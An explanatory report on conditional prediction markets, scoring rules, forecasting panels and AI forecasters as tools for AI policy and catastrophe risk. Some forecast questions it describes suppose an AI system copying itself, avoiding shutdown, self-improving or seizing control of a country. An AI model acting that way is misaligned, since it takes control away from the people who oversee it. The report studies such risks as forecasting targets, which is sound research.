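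It is also doubtful that a government would keep its promise to accept the draw. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a decision-maker's commitment to risk a bad option may not be credible. If legislators had just learned that a law would probably prevent a disaster, they would face strong pressure to ignore a draw that went against it, and voters would probably support them. The promise would be even harder to keep under a treaty, because every signatory would have to accept the draw.

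If traders doubt the government's promise, lying can become profitable again, and the government could hold the lottery without getting honest forecasts. Suppose traders think there is only a 50% chance that the government would honour a draw in favour of the worse-looking policy. In the example with policies A and B, a trader would then expect to gain 0.122 by reporting honestly and 0.156 by reporting 59% for A.

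### Settling a few decisions out of many

Lotteries are easier to accept when there are many similar decisions. In 2022, Dynomight suggested collecting proposals for a hundred experiments, funding five at random and settling the bets on those. The organiser would refund bets on the other 95 and could use the forecasts to decide what to do about those proposals.

An AI policy version might cover 200 decisions by government agencies on whether to require an outside safety audit before buying an AI system. After trading closed, officials would pick ten at random and toss a coin to decide each one. Only bets on those ten would count. In the other 190 cases, the agencies could choose the option with the better forecast.

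The chance that a bet counts is now the same whatever the prices are, so traders can't gain by influencing the decision. Chen and colleagues note that ordinary scoring rules are enough when the chances are fixed. A trader who risked up to $100 on each decision could lose at most $1,000 in total, so the exchange wouldn't need to hold $20,000. Traders could therefore use the same money in many markets, which largely makes up for the small chance that any one bet counts. A sponsor could also use the same subsidy in many markets.

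This could work for harms that stay within one agency, such as leaked data or wrongly refused benefits. It wouldn't work for a national licensing law, which passes or fails only once. It also wouldn't work well for catastrophic risk at individual AI companies, because a disaster caused by one company could harm everyone, including people relying on companies in the other group.

### Forecasting a review instead of the outcome

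Another approach is to pay traders for predicting the decision-maker's private evidence about the options instead of the result of the policy. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, assume that the decision-maker has some such evidence. The decision-maker pays traders according to how close their forecasts were to it. These payments don't depend on the decision, so the decision-maker can always choose the best option.

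For example, a government could commission a confidential review of each policy and let traders bet on whether it will be favourable. Suppose that a policy that would succeed has a 2/3 chance of a favourable review, and one that would fail has a 1/3 chance. A trader who gives A an 80% chance of success should forecast a favourable review with probability

0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 60%

If she gives B a 60% chance, the figure is about 53%. The government can infer her beliefs about the policies from these forecasts. It can also pay her as soon as it publishes the reviews, so she doesn't have to wait decades or survive a catastrophe to collect.

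The method assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the traders' mistakes. If they have all read the same misleading safety report, traders will earn money by predicting the reviewers' error. The government also needs to know how reliable its reviews are. It could learn this from hundreds of routine decisions, but probably not from the first law of its kind.

Wang and Pfeiffer describe two versions of their scheme for a decision-maker with no evidence of its own. In the first, an adviser reveals her evidence in return for a share of the benefits from a good decision, and the other participants forecast that evidence. In the second, two people report their evidence separately and are rewarded if they agree. To stop them from always giving the same answer, the payment rule uses their reports on earlier tasks of the same kind to penalise blind agreement. A one-off AI treaty would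 have no earlier tasks to use for this.

### Paying one expert for a recommendation

A government that needs only the best option, not a forecast for every option, could ask a single expert and pay her $10,000 if the policy she recommends succeeds. If she thought A had an 80% chance of success and B had a 60% chance, she would expect $8,000 from recommending A and $6,000 from recommending B. She would therefore recommend A, and the government could follow her advice without a lottery.

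Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, study payments for a recommendation together with a forecast of what will happen if the decision-maker follows it. One rule that works when the only outcomes are success and failure pays 2*p* − *p*² if the policy succeeds and charges *p*² if it fails, where *p* is the expert's forecast. If the true chance is *q*, her expected payment is

*q* × (2*p* − *p*²) − (1 − *q*) × *p*² = 2*pq* − *p*²

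Her expected payment is highest when *p* equals *q*, so she should report the chance honestly. It is then *q*², which is 0.64 for A and 0.36 for B, so she should also recommend A. If she exaggerated A's chance as 90%, her expected payment would fall to 0.63.

The government learns little about the option it doesn't adopt. According to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), *Decision Scoring Rules* showed that such payments can elicit only the expected value of the recommended option. A legislator would know that the expert preferred the licensing law and how well she expected it to work, but not how much worse she thought the alternative was. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proves that when forecasts cover every option, a scoring rule can lead a forecaster both to the best decision and to a forecast that matches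 what people then observe. Forecasts for options that nobody tries still can't be checked.

It is also unclear how to extend recommendations to several experts who disagree, although combining many people's knowledge is the main reason to use a market. Choosing one person to advise on AI risk would be contentious, since many of the people who know most about it work for AI companies.

### Forecasters with a stake in the decision

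Even the full lottery fails if a trader cares which policy wins. In the example with policies A and B, the lie costs her only 0.1 points, or $10 at $100 a point, and raises B's chance of adoption from 1% to 99%. If she would gain more than about $10 from B, she can expect to profit by lying. To keep a company honest if it would gain $10 billion from B, the market's payments would have to be about a billion times larger.

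*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) proposes compensating an expert for whatever she loses when her forecast leads to a decision she dislikes. If an AI company would lose $10 billion from a licensing law, the government would have to pay it $10 billion for an honest forecast that led to the law. The model also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the event being forecast, whereas an AI law is supposed to affect the risk of a catastrophe.

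The compensation is harder to calculate if the government doesn't know how much the expert stands to gain or lose. *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs* (2026) works out the smallest extra payment that would make an expert reveal both her forecast and her private stake. Because paying for honesty is expensive, the decision-maker may do better by choosing differently than it would if it already knew what the expert knows. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* points out that the lottery can't replace these payments when the forecaster has a stake of her own that doesn't come from the scoring rule.

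In *Carroll Mechanisms*, Brown and McCormick (2026) describe a market design meant to help groups reason and make decisions together. They say using a market to make real-world decisions is generally "a hard problem", and their own design doesn't yet have a principled way to do it.

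## How much trading does a conditional AI market need?

A good payment rule doesn't help if hardly anyone trades. Conditional markets need more trading than ordinary ones because they spread traders over several branches, and because comparing the branches means subtracting or dividing prices that each contain errors.

### Eight markets for three policies

Suppose a government is considering a licensing law, a limit on large training runs and a rule that makes AI companies liable for accidents. It could adopt all, some or none of them, which gives eight possible combinations. Forecasting the chance of a catastrophe under every combination takes eight conditional contracts.

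A sponsor could run an automated market maker for each contract, using the logarithmic rule with *b* at $10,000. If a contract opens at 50 cents, the sponsor can lose at most $6,931 on it. Only one of the eight contracts will count, so that is also the most the sponsor can lose overall. But nobody knows in advance which one will count, so if the exchange treats the eight markets separately, it has to hold $6,931 for each, or $55,452 in total.

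Traders have the same difficulty. Suppose the price is 6% in each of eight equally likely branches, and a trader has evidence that it should be 4%. To correct one branch, she has to spend about $4,055 on "No" contracts. Her expected profit is only $5, compared with $40 if that branch were certain to count. She could expect $40 by correcting all eight, but she would have to lock up more than $32,000.

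Raising the price is much cheaper. Pushing one branch from 6% to 10% costs about $435, which the exchange refunds if the government chooses another combination. For about $1,740, an AI company could make the licensing law look dangerous in all four branches that include it, and it would get back at least three-quarters of that money.

### Subtracting and dividing noisy prices

Suppose a policy would cut the risk of catastrophe from 6% to 4%, and each of the two conditional prices is typically wrong by 3 points. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the difference between them is √(3² + 3²), or about 4 points, which is twice the policy's effect. If the errors also roughly follow a bell curve, the policy will look harmful about a third of the time.

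The error in the difference would fall to one point only if each price were accurate to about 0.7 points. If errors shrink as they do when people average independent opinions, this accuracy would take 18 times as many traders.

Errors that affect both prices equally cancel out. If traders overpay for long shots by two points in both branches, the difference between the two prices is still correct. But the errors may not cancel when one branch is much less likely than the other, because the cost of waiting allows larger errors in the unlikely branch.

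When AGI is unlikely, dividing one contract's price by another's magnifies pricing errors. If a contract on AGI trades at 10 cents and one on both AGI and a catastrophe trades at 2 cents, the implied risk of catastrophe given AGI is 20%. If someone pushes the second price up to 3 cents, the implied risk rises to 30%. With AGI at 40 cents, the same one-cent error would change the implied risk by only 2.5 percentage points. A contract that refunds traders if AGI doesn't arrive avoids the division, but with AGI at 10%, traders should expect a refund nine times out of ten.

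### Where the trading is

*Prediction markets* (Gerlacher and Cohen, 2026) puts 2025 trading volume at over $27 billion on Polymarket and $23.8 billion on Kalshi. Very little of this trading was on questions about policy or catastrophe. The magazine Asterisk (2026) found that sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections made up over 80% of Polymarket's volume, and sports alone made up roughly 90% of Kalshi's.

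Asterisk counted dozens of AI markets with a total volume of $25 million, while traders had put $288 million into whether the US government would shut down. Most of the AI markets are about which company will have the top model on a certain date, and Asterisk considers them too poor to help anyone choose a supplier or a regulation.

Volume also overstates how much money people risk. According to Gerlacher and Cohen, someone who buys a contract for five cents adds a dollar to the volume. They cite an estimate that customers risked about $2 billion on US prediction markets in March 2026, when the volume of Kalshi's sports contracts alone was almost $10 billion. The overstatement is greatest for cheap contracts, and a contract on an AI catastrophe would probably be cheap.

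An Asterisk article classified 6,797 of about 194,000 markets as potentially useful. By early 2026, the median market in that group had a volume of about $42,000. Split evenly among the eight branches of a conditional market, that volume would come to about $5,250 per branch.

Kalshi's early markets on Covid-19 had more than that, about $8,000 each, and Asterisk describes even this as too little to be credible. A week before the Omicron variant hit, one contract gave a 3% chance that German cases would pass 35,000 in the last week of December 2021. It resolved to "Yes". Events with a 3% chance sometimes happen, but Asterisk reports that these markets had several big misses.

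### Does more trading make prices more accurate?

An article in Asterisk compared volume with accuracy for markets on Kalshi and Polymarket between January 2024 and March 2026. Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample, those with more trading were more accurate. This is encouraging for a market on AI catastrophe, which would run for years, though some of today's AI markets last only a week. But the result is a correlation, and busy markets may be more accurate because there is better public information about their subjects. The author runs a company that provides AI forecasts, which compete with prediction markets.

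In shorter markets, there was no statistically significant relationship. Asterisk suggests that entertaining subjects may attract badly informed traders, or that a large volume may come from a few people betting thousands of dollars each. Gerlacher and Cohen cite an analysis in which 2% of Polymarket's traders produced 90% of its volume. A conditional AI market could therefore have a high volume and still reflect the views of only a few people.

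Growth in sports betting doesn't seem to help much either. According to Asterisk, useful markets have not become more accurate since early 2025, and their median volume has fallen from its peak in late 2024.

### Why so few people bet on AI policy

Many financial markets rely on hedgers, who trade to protect themselves against a loss. Gerlacher and Cohen give the example of a company that fears higher taxes under a Democratic Congress and bets on the Democrats winning. Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh say in their Empiricrafting proposal that firms haven't yet created enough demand for hedges against AI's effects on jobs.

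Conditional contracts are also awkward for hedging. An insurer that would lose $1 million in an AI catastrophe wants to be paid regardless of which laws are in force. With eight branches, it would have to buy a million contracts in each, while a million ordinary contracts on the catastrophe would give the same cover. An AI company that fears a licensing law wants money if the law passes, but a contract on catastrophe given the law would pay only if a catastrophe also happened.

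Without hedgers, a market depends on people who think they can win. In a 2024 essay, Nick Whitaker and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that savers would always prefer stocks and bonds, which grow over time, to bets in which every gain is somebody else's loss. They also expected gamblers to avoid slow, obscure questions, leaving professionals with nobody to win money from. Prediction markets have since become popular, but Hanania thinks the argument still holds for serious questions because the growth came from bets that settle quickly.

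Professional market makers have another problem because they post prices for others to accept. Gerlacher and Cohen explain that anyone who sees the news first can trade at the old price before the market maker has time to change it. If an AI company disclosed a serious accident, a market maker covering the three policies would have to change eight prices at once.

Few people pay for the information either. A government that wants a market's forecast can read the price for free, and Kalshi claims that 70% of its visitors look at the odds without trading. A former chief technology officer of Metaculus writes in Asterisk that Metaculus has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years with minimal effect on institutions. Its conditional questions haven't found regular users either. If that is right, subsidies could make conditional AI markets more accurate without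 leading anyone to act on the forecasts.

### Contracts on death and disaster

US law doesn't ban contracts just because they concern death or disaster. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* lists natural disasters among the subjects people already trade. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these exchanges, can block a contract that involves unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming if it finds the contract contrary to the public interest.

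Under a rule the CFTC (2026) proposed in June, whether a contract involves war or terrorism would depend on the event that settles it. For example, a contract on how much oil passes through the Strait of Hormuz wouldn't involve war, even though a war would affect the answer. Terrorism would be involved in a contract on whether a politically motivated cyberattack shuts down New York's electricity transmission for more than a day.

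A neutrally worded contract can still involve assassination. The CFTC's example is a contract on whether the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro is out of office by a certain date, because killing him is one way to make it pay out. The exchange can avoid this by listing which ways of leaving office count, such as electoral defeat, resignation or natural death.

By the same reasoning, a contract on AI killing a million people would probably involve terrorism or war, since somebody could use AI in an attack. An exchange could restrict the contract to accidents, but its price would exclude the risk of deliberate misuse, including most of the biological attacks that Abaluck's example covers. Contracts on official employment figures or on whether Congress passes a licensing law should fall outside the list.

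Under the proposal, the CFTC wouldn't automatically block a contract that involves a listed activity. K&L Gates' *2026 Mid-Year Prediction Market Report* (2026) explains that the agency would weigh benefits, such as hedging and useful information, against risks such as manipulation and leaks. Exchanges can certify their own contracts and start trading before a 90-day review ends. A 2011 rule banned any contract that referred to a listed activity, so the proposal is less restrictive for catastrophe markets.

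The CFTC approved a final rule on 4 December 2026, according to The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026). The rule may treat some of the June examples differently. It takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register. Hindustan Times' *US backs prediction markets with new rules on betting* reports that Senator Adam Schiff wants Congress to strike it down.

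Some bills in Congress would be much stricter. K&L Gates describes two of them. The Death Bets Act would ban contracts relating to "war, death, or similar activities", which would rule out a contract on a deadly AI catastrophe. The STOP Corrupt Bets Act would ban contracts on actions by the US government, which could rule out making such a contract conditional on a federal licensing law. *The Prediction Market Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, describes a third bill, which would let the CFTC block contracts involving violence. At least 21 bills on prediction markets were before Congress in late August, and none had left committee.

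These rules matter for anyone who wants to open a real-money catastrophe market in the United States, but they can't be the main reason such markets are thin. Manifold lists extinction markets freely, yet its most elaborate one attracted two traders. Astral Codex Ten points out that Polymarket operated offshore for years and concentrated on geopolitics, including wars, which US regulators dislike people betting on. Polymarket still doesn't seem to have listed a contract conditional on AGI.

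### Paying people to post prices

Polymarket pays "liquidity rewards" to traders who post competitive offers to buy and sell. Before the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, one of its active traders noted that the site was spending an average of $17,000 a day on these rewards. It offered only $5 a day for the market on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the Olympiad.

The trader looked for donors to raise the rewards to $30 a day on each of ten AI markets for six months, which would cost about $55,000 in total. The trader hoped that more liquidity would attract the best traders, who ignore markets where they can bet only small amounts. The trader expected a significant improvement at $30 a day and smaller gains from higher rewards, and admitted to having a financial interest in the plan.

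It is unclear whether anyone funded it. Polymarket had no formal process for outside donations at the time. Empiricrafting reports that Polymarket now lets outsiders sponsor markets and that Kalshi may soon do the same. US exchanges must certify their incentive programmes to the CFTC, whose staff have seen a growing number of deficient filings, according to Law360's *CFTC Flags Lapses In Event Contract Filings On Incentives*.

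The same rewards would buy much less in a conditional market. A question about three policies has eight branches, and paying $30 a day in each for six months would cost about $44,000, so the whole $55,000 would cover little more than one such question. The payments also go to anyone who posts prices, whether or not they know anything about AI. They improve the forecast only if better-informed traders then correct those prices.

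### What a sponsor might have to spend

Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh want AI companies, other large technology firms and philanthropists to sponsor markets on AI's effects. They argue that a thin market tends to stay thin, because traders avoid markets where they can't buy or sell without moving the price. A sponsor could take both sides of the contracts itself, but it might be left holding the losing ones. Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh prefer that sponsors pay other people to post prices, and they hope a busy market would eventually sustain itself.

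They don't know how much money this would take, but the logarithmic rule gives a rough idea. Suppose a trader has to do $2,000 worth of research to discover that a market's opening price is wrong. The table shows how large *b* must be for her to earn that much on average by correcting it, ignoring the cost of waiting.

| | Small error, eight branches | Large error, two branches |
|---|---|---|
| Correction to the price | 6% to 4% | 20% to 10% |
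| Chance that the branch counts | 1 in 8 | 1 in 2 |
| *b* needed | $4 million | $109,000 |
| Sponsor's maximum loss if there is a catastrophe | $11.3 million | $175,000 |
| Sponsor's maximum loss if there isn't | $248,000 | $24,000 |

A sponsor with a few hundred thousand dollars could therefore run a useful market on one law that people expect to have a large effect. The sponsor couldn't afford to look for small differences among many combinations of policies, which probably rules out using markets for most fine-tuning of AI laws.

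Ordinary contracts on AI's effects could be expensive too if a sponsor wanted to cover every occupation. Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh suggest contracts on employment in different occupations one, two and five years ahead. Official US statistics cover about 830 occupations, so this would take about 2,490 contracts. Rewards of $30 a day on each would cost about $27 million a year, although a sponsor could start with a few dozen contracts.

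An AI company that sponsors a market on AI laws has an interest in the result. It could choose the questions and stop paying for the ones it disliked, though it wouldn't set the prices. A reader of the proposal worried that a few big sponsors with similar views could produce a busy market with a price that implies high confidence but adds no new information.

Hanania thinks money alone won't attract the right people. He suggests Polymarket could have worked with a university or a serious news organisation to give good forecasters prestige as well as profit. He imagines something like Metaculus with real money and expects it would need heavy subsidies.

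### One pool of money for linked questions

A combinatorial market uses a single market maker for every combination of answers to a set of questions. Three yes-or-no questions about policies and one about a catastrophe have 16 combinations of answers. With *b* at $10,000 and equal starting prices, the sponsor can lose at most $10,000 × ln 16, or $27,726. In return, the sponsor gets forecasts of whether each policy will pass and of the risk of catastrophe under each of the eight combinations of policy outcomes.

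Running the same 11 markets separately would tie up $76,246. The maximum loss would still be $27,726, because the sponsor could lose $6,931 on each of the three policy markets and another $6,931 on the one branch that counted. With a shared pool, the sponsor doesn't have to set aside money for losses that can't all happen.

Traders can also update many prices at once. Suppose the market puts the chance of a licensing law passing at 40%, and the risk of catastrophe at 6% with the law and 4% without it. A trader who thinks both risk estimates are too low could spend $469 on 6,931 ordinary catastrophe contracts. The program would then raise the two conditional prices to 11.3% and 7.7%. It would also raise the estimated chance of the law passing to 40.5%, even if she had no opinion about that.

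The number of combinations doubles with each added yes-or-no question. Thirty questions have more than a billion combinations, so the program would have to ignore some of the links between questions to calculate prices quickly. Kalshi and Polymarket match buyers with sellers instead of using a program like this, but they already offer sports parlays, which combine several bets into one. A contract on both AGI and a catastrophe would work the same way.

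But a shared pool doesn't make research more profitable. If *b* stays at $10,000, a trader who corrects the forecast in one of eight equally likely branches from 6% to 4% would still expect to earn $5.

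## What do forecasting panels and AI forecasters learn from conditional questions?

A trader who expects to earn $5 won't spend a week studying AI policy, but someone could pay her to do it. Forecasting panels ask selected people directly for conditional probabilities, so they can collect forecasts for every branch, even those that will almost certainly never happen. Researchers have run several such panels on AI since 2022, and AI systems can now answer the same questions for a few dollars.

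### Extinction risk given AGI

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, without assuming that anyone would build AGI. A later survey asked the same question assuming AGI by 2070. According to Hadshar, the 78 superforecasters who took the survey had given a median risk of 0.225% by 2100 in the tournament, and they gave 1% in the survey. The AI experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6%, although only about 20 of them answered the survey.

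The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or would transform the world as profoundly. Another version of the question assumed instead that world output would exceed its previous annual record by more than 15%. The superforecasters again gave 1%, but the experts gave a much lower forecast than before, at 3%.

Some of the increase may come from the wording. The tournament asked about AI causing extinction or reducing the population below 5,000, while the survey asked for the probability of human extinction without naming a cause. Superforecasters in the full tournament had put the risk of extinction from all causes at 1%, the same as their later figure given AGI. Some of them may have included wars and pandemics in the later figure.

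If both of the superforecasters' figures refer to extinction by AI, anyone who held both views would have to put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 22.5% or less. Metaculus forecasters now expect general AI long before 2070, so the 0.225% is probably out of date, but the 1% may not be.

### Which events would change forecasters' minds?

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for earlier events that would reveal the most about the risk of AI reducing humanity below 5,000 people by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each suggested events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change their forecast of that risk. The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how high the risk would be with and without it.

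The researchers ranked the questions by their "value of information", which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to change her view. The squared penalty for wrong forecasts can illustrate the idea. Somebody who puts the risk of catastrophe at 4% expects a penalty of 0.04 × 0.96, or 0.0384. An oracle who told her the truth would reduce this to zero. Learning whether an earlier event has happened removes part of it:

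| Event | Chance | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Share of the penalty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system causes a serious accident | 10% | 22% | 2% | 9.4% |
| An AI system seizes control of a country | 0.1% | 80% | 3.9% | 1.5% |
| AI revenue doubles | 50% | 5% | 3% | 0.3% |

The seizure of a country would change her mind the most, but she will almost certainly learn only that it hasn't happened. Either answer to the revenue question is plausible, but neither would change her mind much.

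McCaslin and colleagues, whose study is behind Manifold's market with eight conditions, compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average, a statistically significant difference. Their best question overall, about AI causing many deaths without an effective response, scored 6.34% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

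The popular questions were easy to beat, since nobody had written them to predict extinction. The eight raters also made quick judgements about tiny probabilities and had to predict their own reactions. A forecaster might say that seeing an AI system seek power would triple her estimate, then find reasons to dismiss the evidence when it came. The researchers suggest checking in 2030 whether people change their views as they expected to.

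In a related 2023 project, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for questions that would settle a disagreement over AI risk. It brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading and debate. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project. The sceptics' median forecast of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

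One of the best questions they found for 2030 was whether evaluators would discover dangerous abilities in AI systems, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. But the institute calculated that a top question would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups on average. It also pointed out that if a single question could settle such a large disagreement, the two groups would probably disagree less already.

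Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the worried group 88%. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

### Assuming faster AI progress

More recent panels have found a similar pattern. In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight people with experience of forecasting AI and ten superforecasters about AI progress tripling in speed before 2029. Tripling meant that "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, would grow as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2023.

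The experts put the chance of this at 20% and the superforecasters at 8%. When they assumed that AI systems would beat human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, close to the experts' 20.5%. Assuming success on a benchmark of day-long research tasks made little difference to either group's forecast, because many forecasters already expected it by 2027.

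The groups disagreed much more about the effects on society. The events included a disaster on the scale of Covid-19 and a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates by similar factors when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, so the gap remained. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were divided on this, so the two groups were partly answering different questions. METR warns that some of the medians are fragile, because individual answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

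For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger survey between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample included 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They forecast the US economy under three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. The economists gave that scenario a 14% chance on average.

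| Median forecast | Growth a year, 2045–2049: overall | Growth: given rapid progress | Adults in the labour force, 2050: overall | Labour force: given rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Even with rapid AI progress, the economists expected growth of only 3.5%, less than the US had in the 1950s and 1960s. They argued that businesses take decades to adopt new technologies fully, and that an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips would also hold growth back. Metaculus forecasters expect more than twice as much growth, 7.41%, for the world five years after AGI.

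Karger and colleagues broke down the total variance in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030. Disagreement about what would happen within a scenario made up 16.1%, disagreement about which scenario would occur made up 0.3%, and each economist's own uncertainty made up the rest. This suggests that economists would still disagree about growth even if they knew how quickly AI would advance. Some of them may have understood the "rapid" scenario differently, perhaps picturing excellent software with clumsy robots, but the researchers think this had only a limited effect.

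### Forecasting the effects of a policy

In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, held a two-day workshop on AI policy. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports forecasts from about 20 participants, with an average of five or six answering each question. They gave a 90% chance that AI agents would repeatedly improve their own software if there were no rules to stop language models from calling themselves through their developers' interfaces, and a 67% chance if there were such rules.

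Aldred concludes that promoting these rules could have a high impact. If the rules cause the whole 23-point difference, raising their chance of adoption from 7% to 17% would make self-improvement about 2.3 percentage points less likely. But governments might adopt the rules only after an alarming case of self-improvement, in which case the comparison would understate their benefit. The participants expected a similar reaction in another forecast, giving a 30% chance of US limits on training computation by 2025 if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first, compared with 10% otherwise.

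That condition was also much easier to meet than it sounds. A disaster counted as a "moderate catastrophe" if it led a head of state or senior minister from one of five major powers to express concern publicly. Participants gave the condition an 80% chance of being met by 2030.

Karger's team avoided the problem by telling participants to estimate each policy's effect in isolation and to ignore the circumstances in which a government might adopt it. The table shows the economists' median forecasts for 2030, in percentage points. The ranges cover their answers with and without the assumption of rapid AI progress.

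| Policy | Effect on annual growth | Effect on labour force participation |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining for displaced workers, worth up to $25,000 a year | +0.1 to +0.2 | +0.5 to +1 |
| More generous unemployment insurance | 0 | 0 |
| $1,000 a month for every adult | 0 | −2 |
| Government programme to speed up AI, costing 0.4% of GDP | +0.2 to +0.3 | 0 |
| Tax on heavy electricity use by AI | 0 | 0 |
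| Guaranteed job paying at least $15 an hour | 0 | +1 to +2 |

The economists' policy preferences did not closely follow these forecasts. The job guarantee had the largest expected effect on participation, but only 13.7% of economists supported it. More generous unemployment insurance had no expected effect on either measure, yet 62.3% supported it, some because they thought it would stabilise society. A futarchy that measured welfare only by growth and employment would leave out other considerations like this one.

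### What panels avoid and what they don't

Panel members don't lose anything if a condition fails. Karger and colleagues paid experts $100 an hour for five to ten hours, so the fees for all 69 economists came to at most $69,000. A sponsor could lose more than twice as much on a market about a single law. The experts didn't have to lock up money until 2050 or survive a catastrophe to collect their fees. The researchers could also check the forecasts for contradictions and ask the experts to correct them.

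But a fee doesn't reward forecasters for accuracy. The economists could win $500 prizes for their written reasoning, which readers can judge immediately, but nobody will know until 2050 whether the forecasts were accurate. Forecasts for scenarios that don't occur can never be scored. Panels also have no equivalent of a market's outside traders, who can correct a price they know is wrong.

The results depend on who takes part. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the 2023 debate, and others in the effective altruism movement recommended the debate's worried participants. The gap between 20% and 0.12% therefore shows how far two selected groups can disagree, but it doesn't show how opinion divides among experts generally. Karger's team contacted 4,866 experts and received 147 completed surveys, about 3%. They adjusted the economists' results for experience and location, but people who agreed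 to spend a day on the survey may still have had unusual views.

Confounding also remains a problem. Karger and colleagues estimate that AI would account for about 10 million lost jobs by 2050 under rapid progress, based on labour force participation of 55.0% in the rapid scenario and 59.2% in the slow one. They warn in a footnote that these worlds probably differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't isolate AI's effect.

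### How accurate are AI forecasters?

AI systems can now match very good human forecasters on ordinary short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, uses a benchmark whose questions come from prediction markets and public databases, according to Epoch AI. In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and that the contest covered only about four months.

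Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity, objecting that the institute compares new AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024. Good Judgment certifies superforecasters, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is reasonable. Dominus (2026) found a different weakness. On questions taken from markets, the benchmark gives forecasters the current price. By 11 August the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters, and none had beaten that price by a statistically convincing margin. An AI can therefore do well on these questions mainly by copying the market, which wouldn't help on questions without a good price to copy.

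Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Apparently, they didn't fully understand the concept of a conditional question. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement and think AI is still worse than the top superforecasters at these questions.

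Researchers are also looking for a way to test causal forecasts. In the strategy game Freeciv, they can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, which is impossible in the real world. They can then compare an AI's forecast of the decision's effect with what happens in the game. This may show whether the AI can tell correlation from cause.

Both human superforecasters and AI systems have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Astral Codex Ten asked the institute's experts whether telling an AI to assume that AGI is near would help. They replied that the AI then gives higher numbers on every question about AI without really working out the consequences. Long-term forecasts are largely untested as well. A question about catastrophe given AGI is conditional, long-term and about AI progress, so a win in the Metaculus Cup is weak evidence that an AI would answer it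 well.

### AI forecasts as a trigger for regulation

Abaluck still wants regulators to use AI forecasts. Many existing proposals require safeguards once a model has shown a dangerous ability, which he thinks could be too late. In his June 2026 proposal, a government agency or its contractor would run several AI "evaluators" with read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company.

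Each evaluator would estimate the chance of particular disasters over the next one, three, six and 12 months, assuming the company's current and planned research continues. If the estimates passed a threshold, regulators would pause development and human auditors would investigate. Work could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed lower for a fixed period.

Abaluck doesn't say exactly where the threshold should be. He thinks a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would require immediate action, but notes that much smaller risks could also justify a shutdown.

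He wants evaluators to show first that they can accurately forecast more frequent events, such as release dates, benchmark scores and minor biosecurity failures. They should have to beat superforecasters and prediction markets on the same questions. Until they match superforecasters, human forecasts should supplement theirs. This would test how well the evaluators use inside information, but not whether a 3% forecast of disaster should have been 1%. Over 100 comparable company-years, a 3% risk would lead to three disasters on average and a 1% risk to one, and nobody should wait for that evidence.

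The trigger also prevents the most important forecasts from being tested. Suppose regulators pause research whenever the estimated risk exceeds 5%. If an evaluator estimates 8%, research will pause. The forecast was conditional on research continuing, so it will go unscored, much like a void bet, and evaluators that exaggerate high risks might never be detected.

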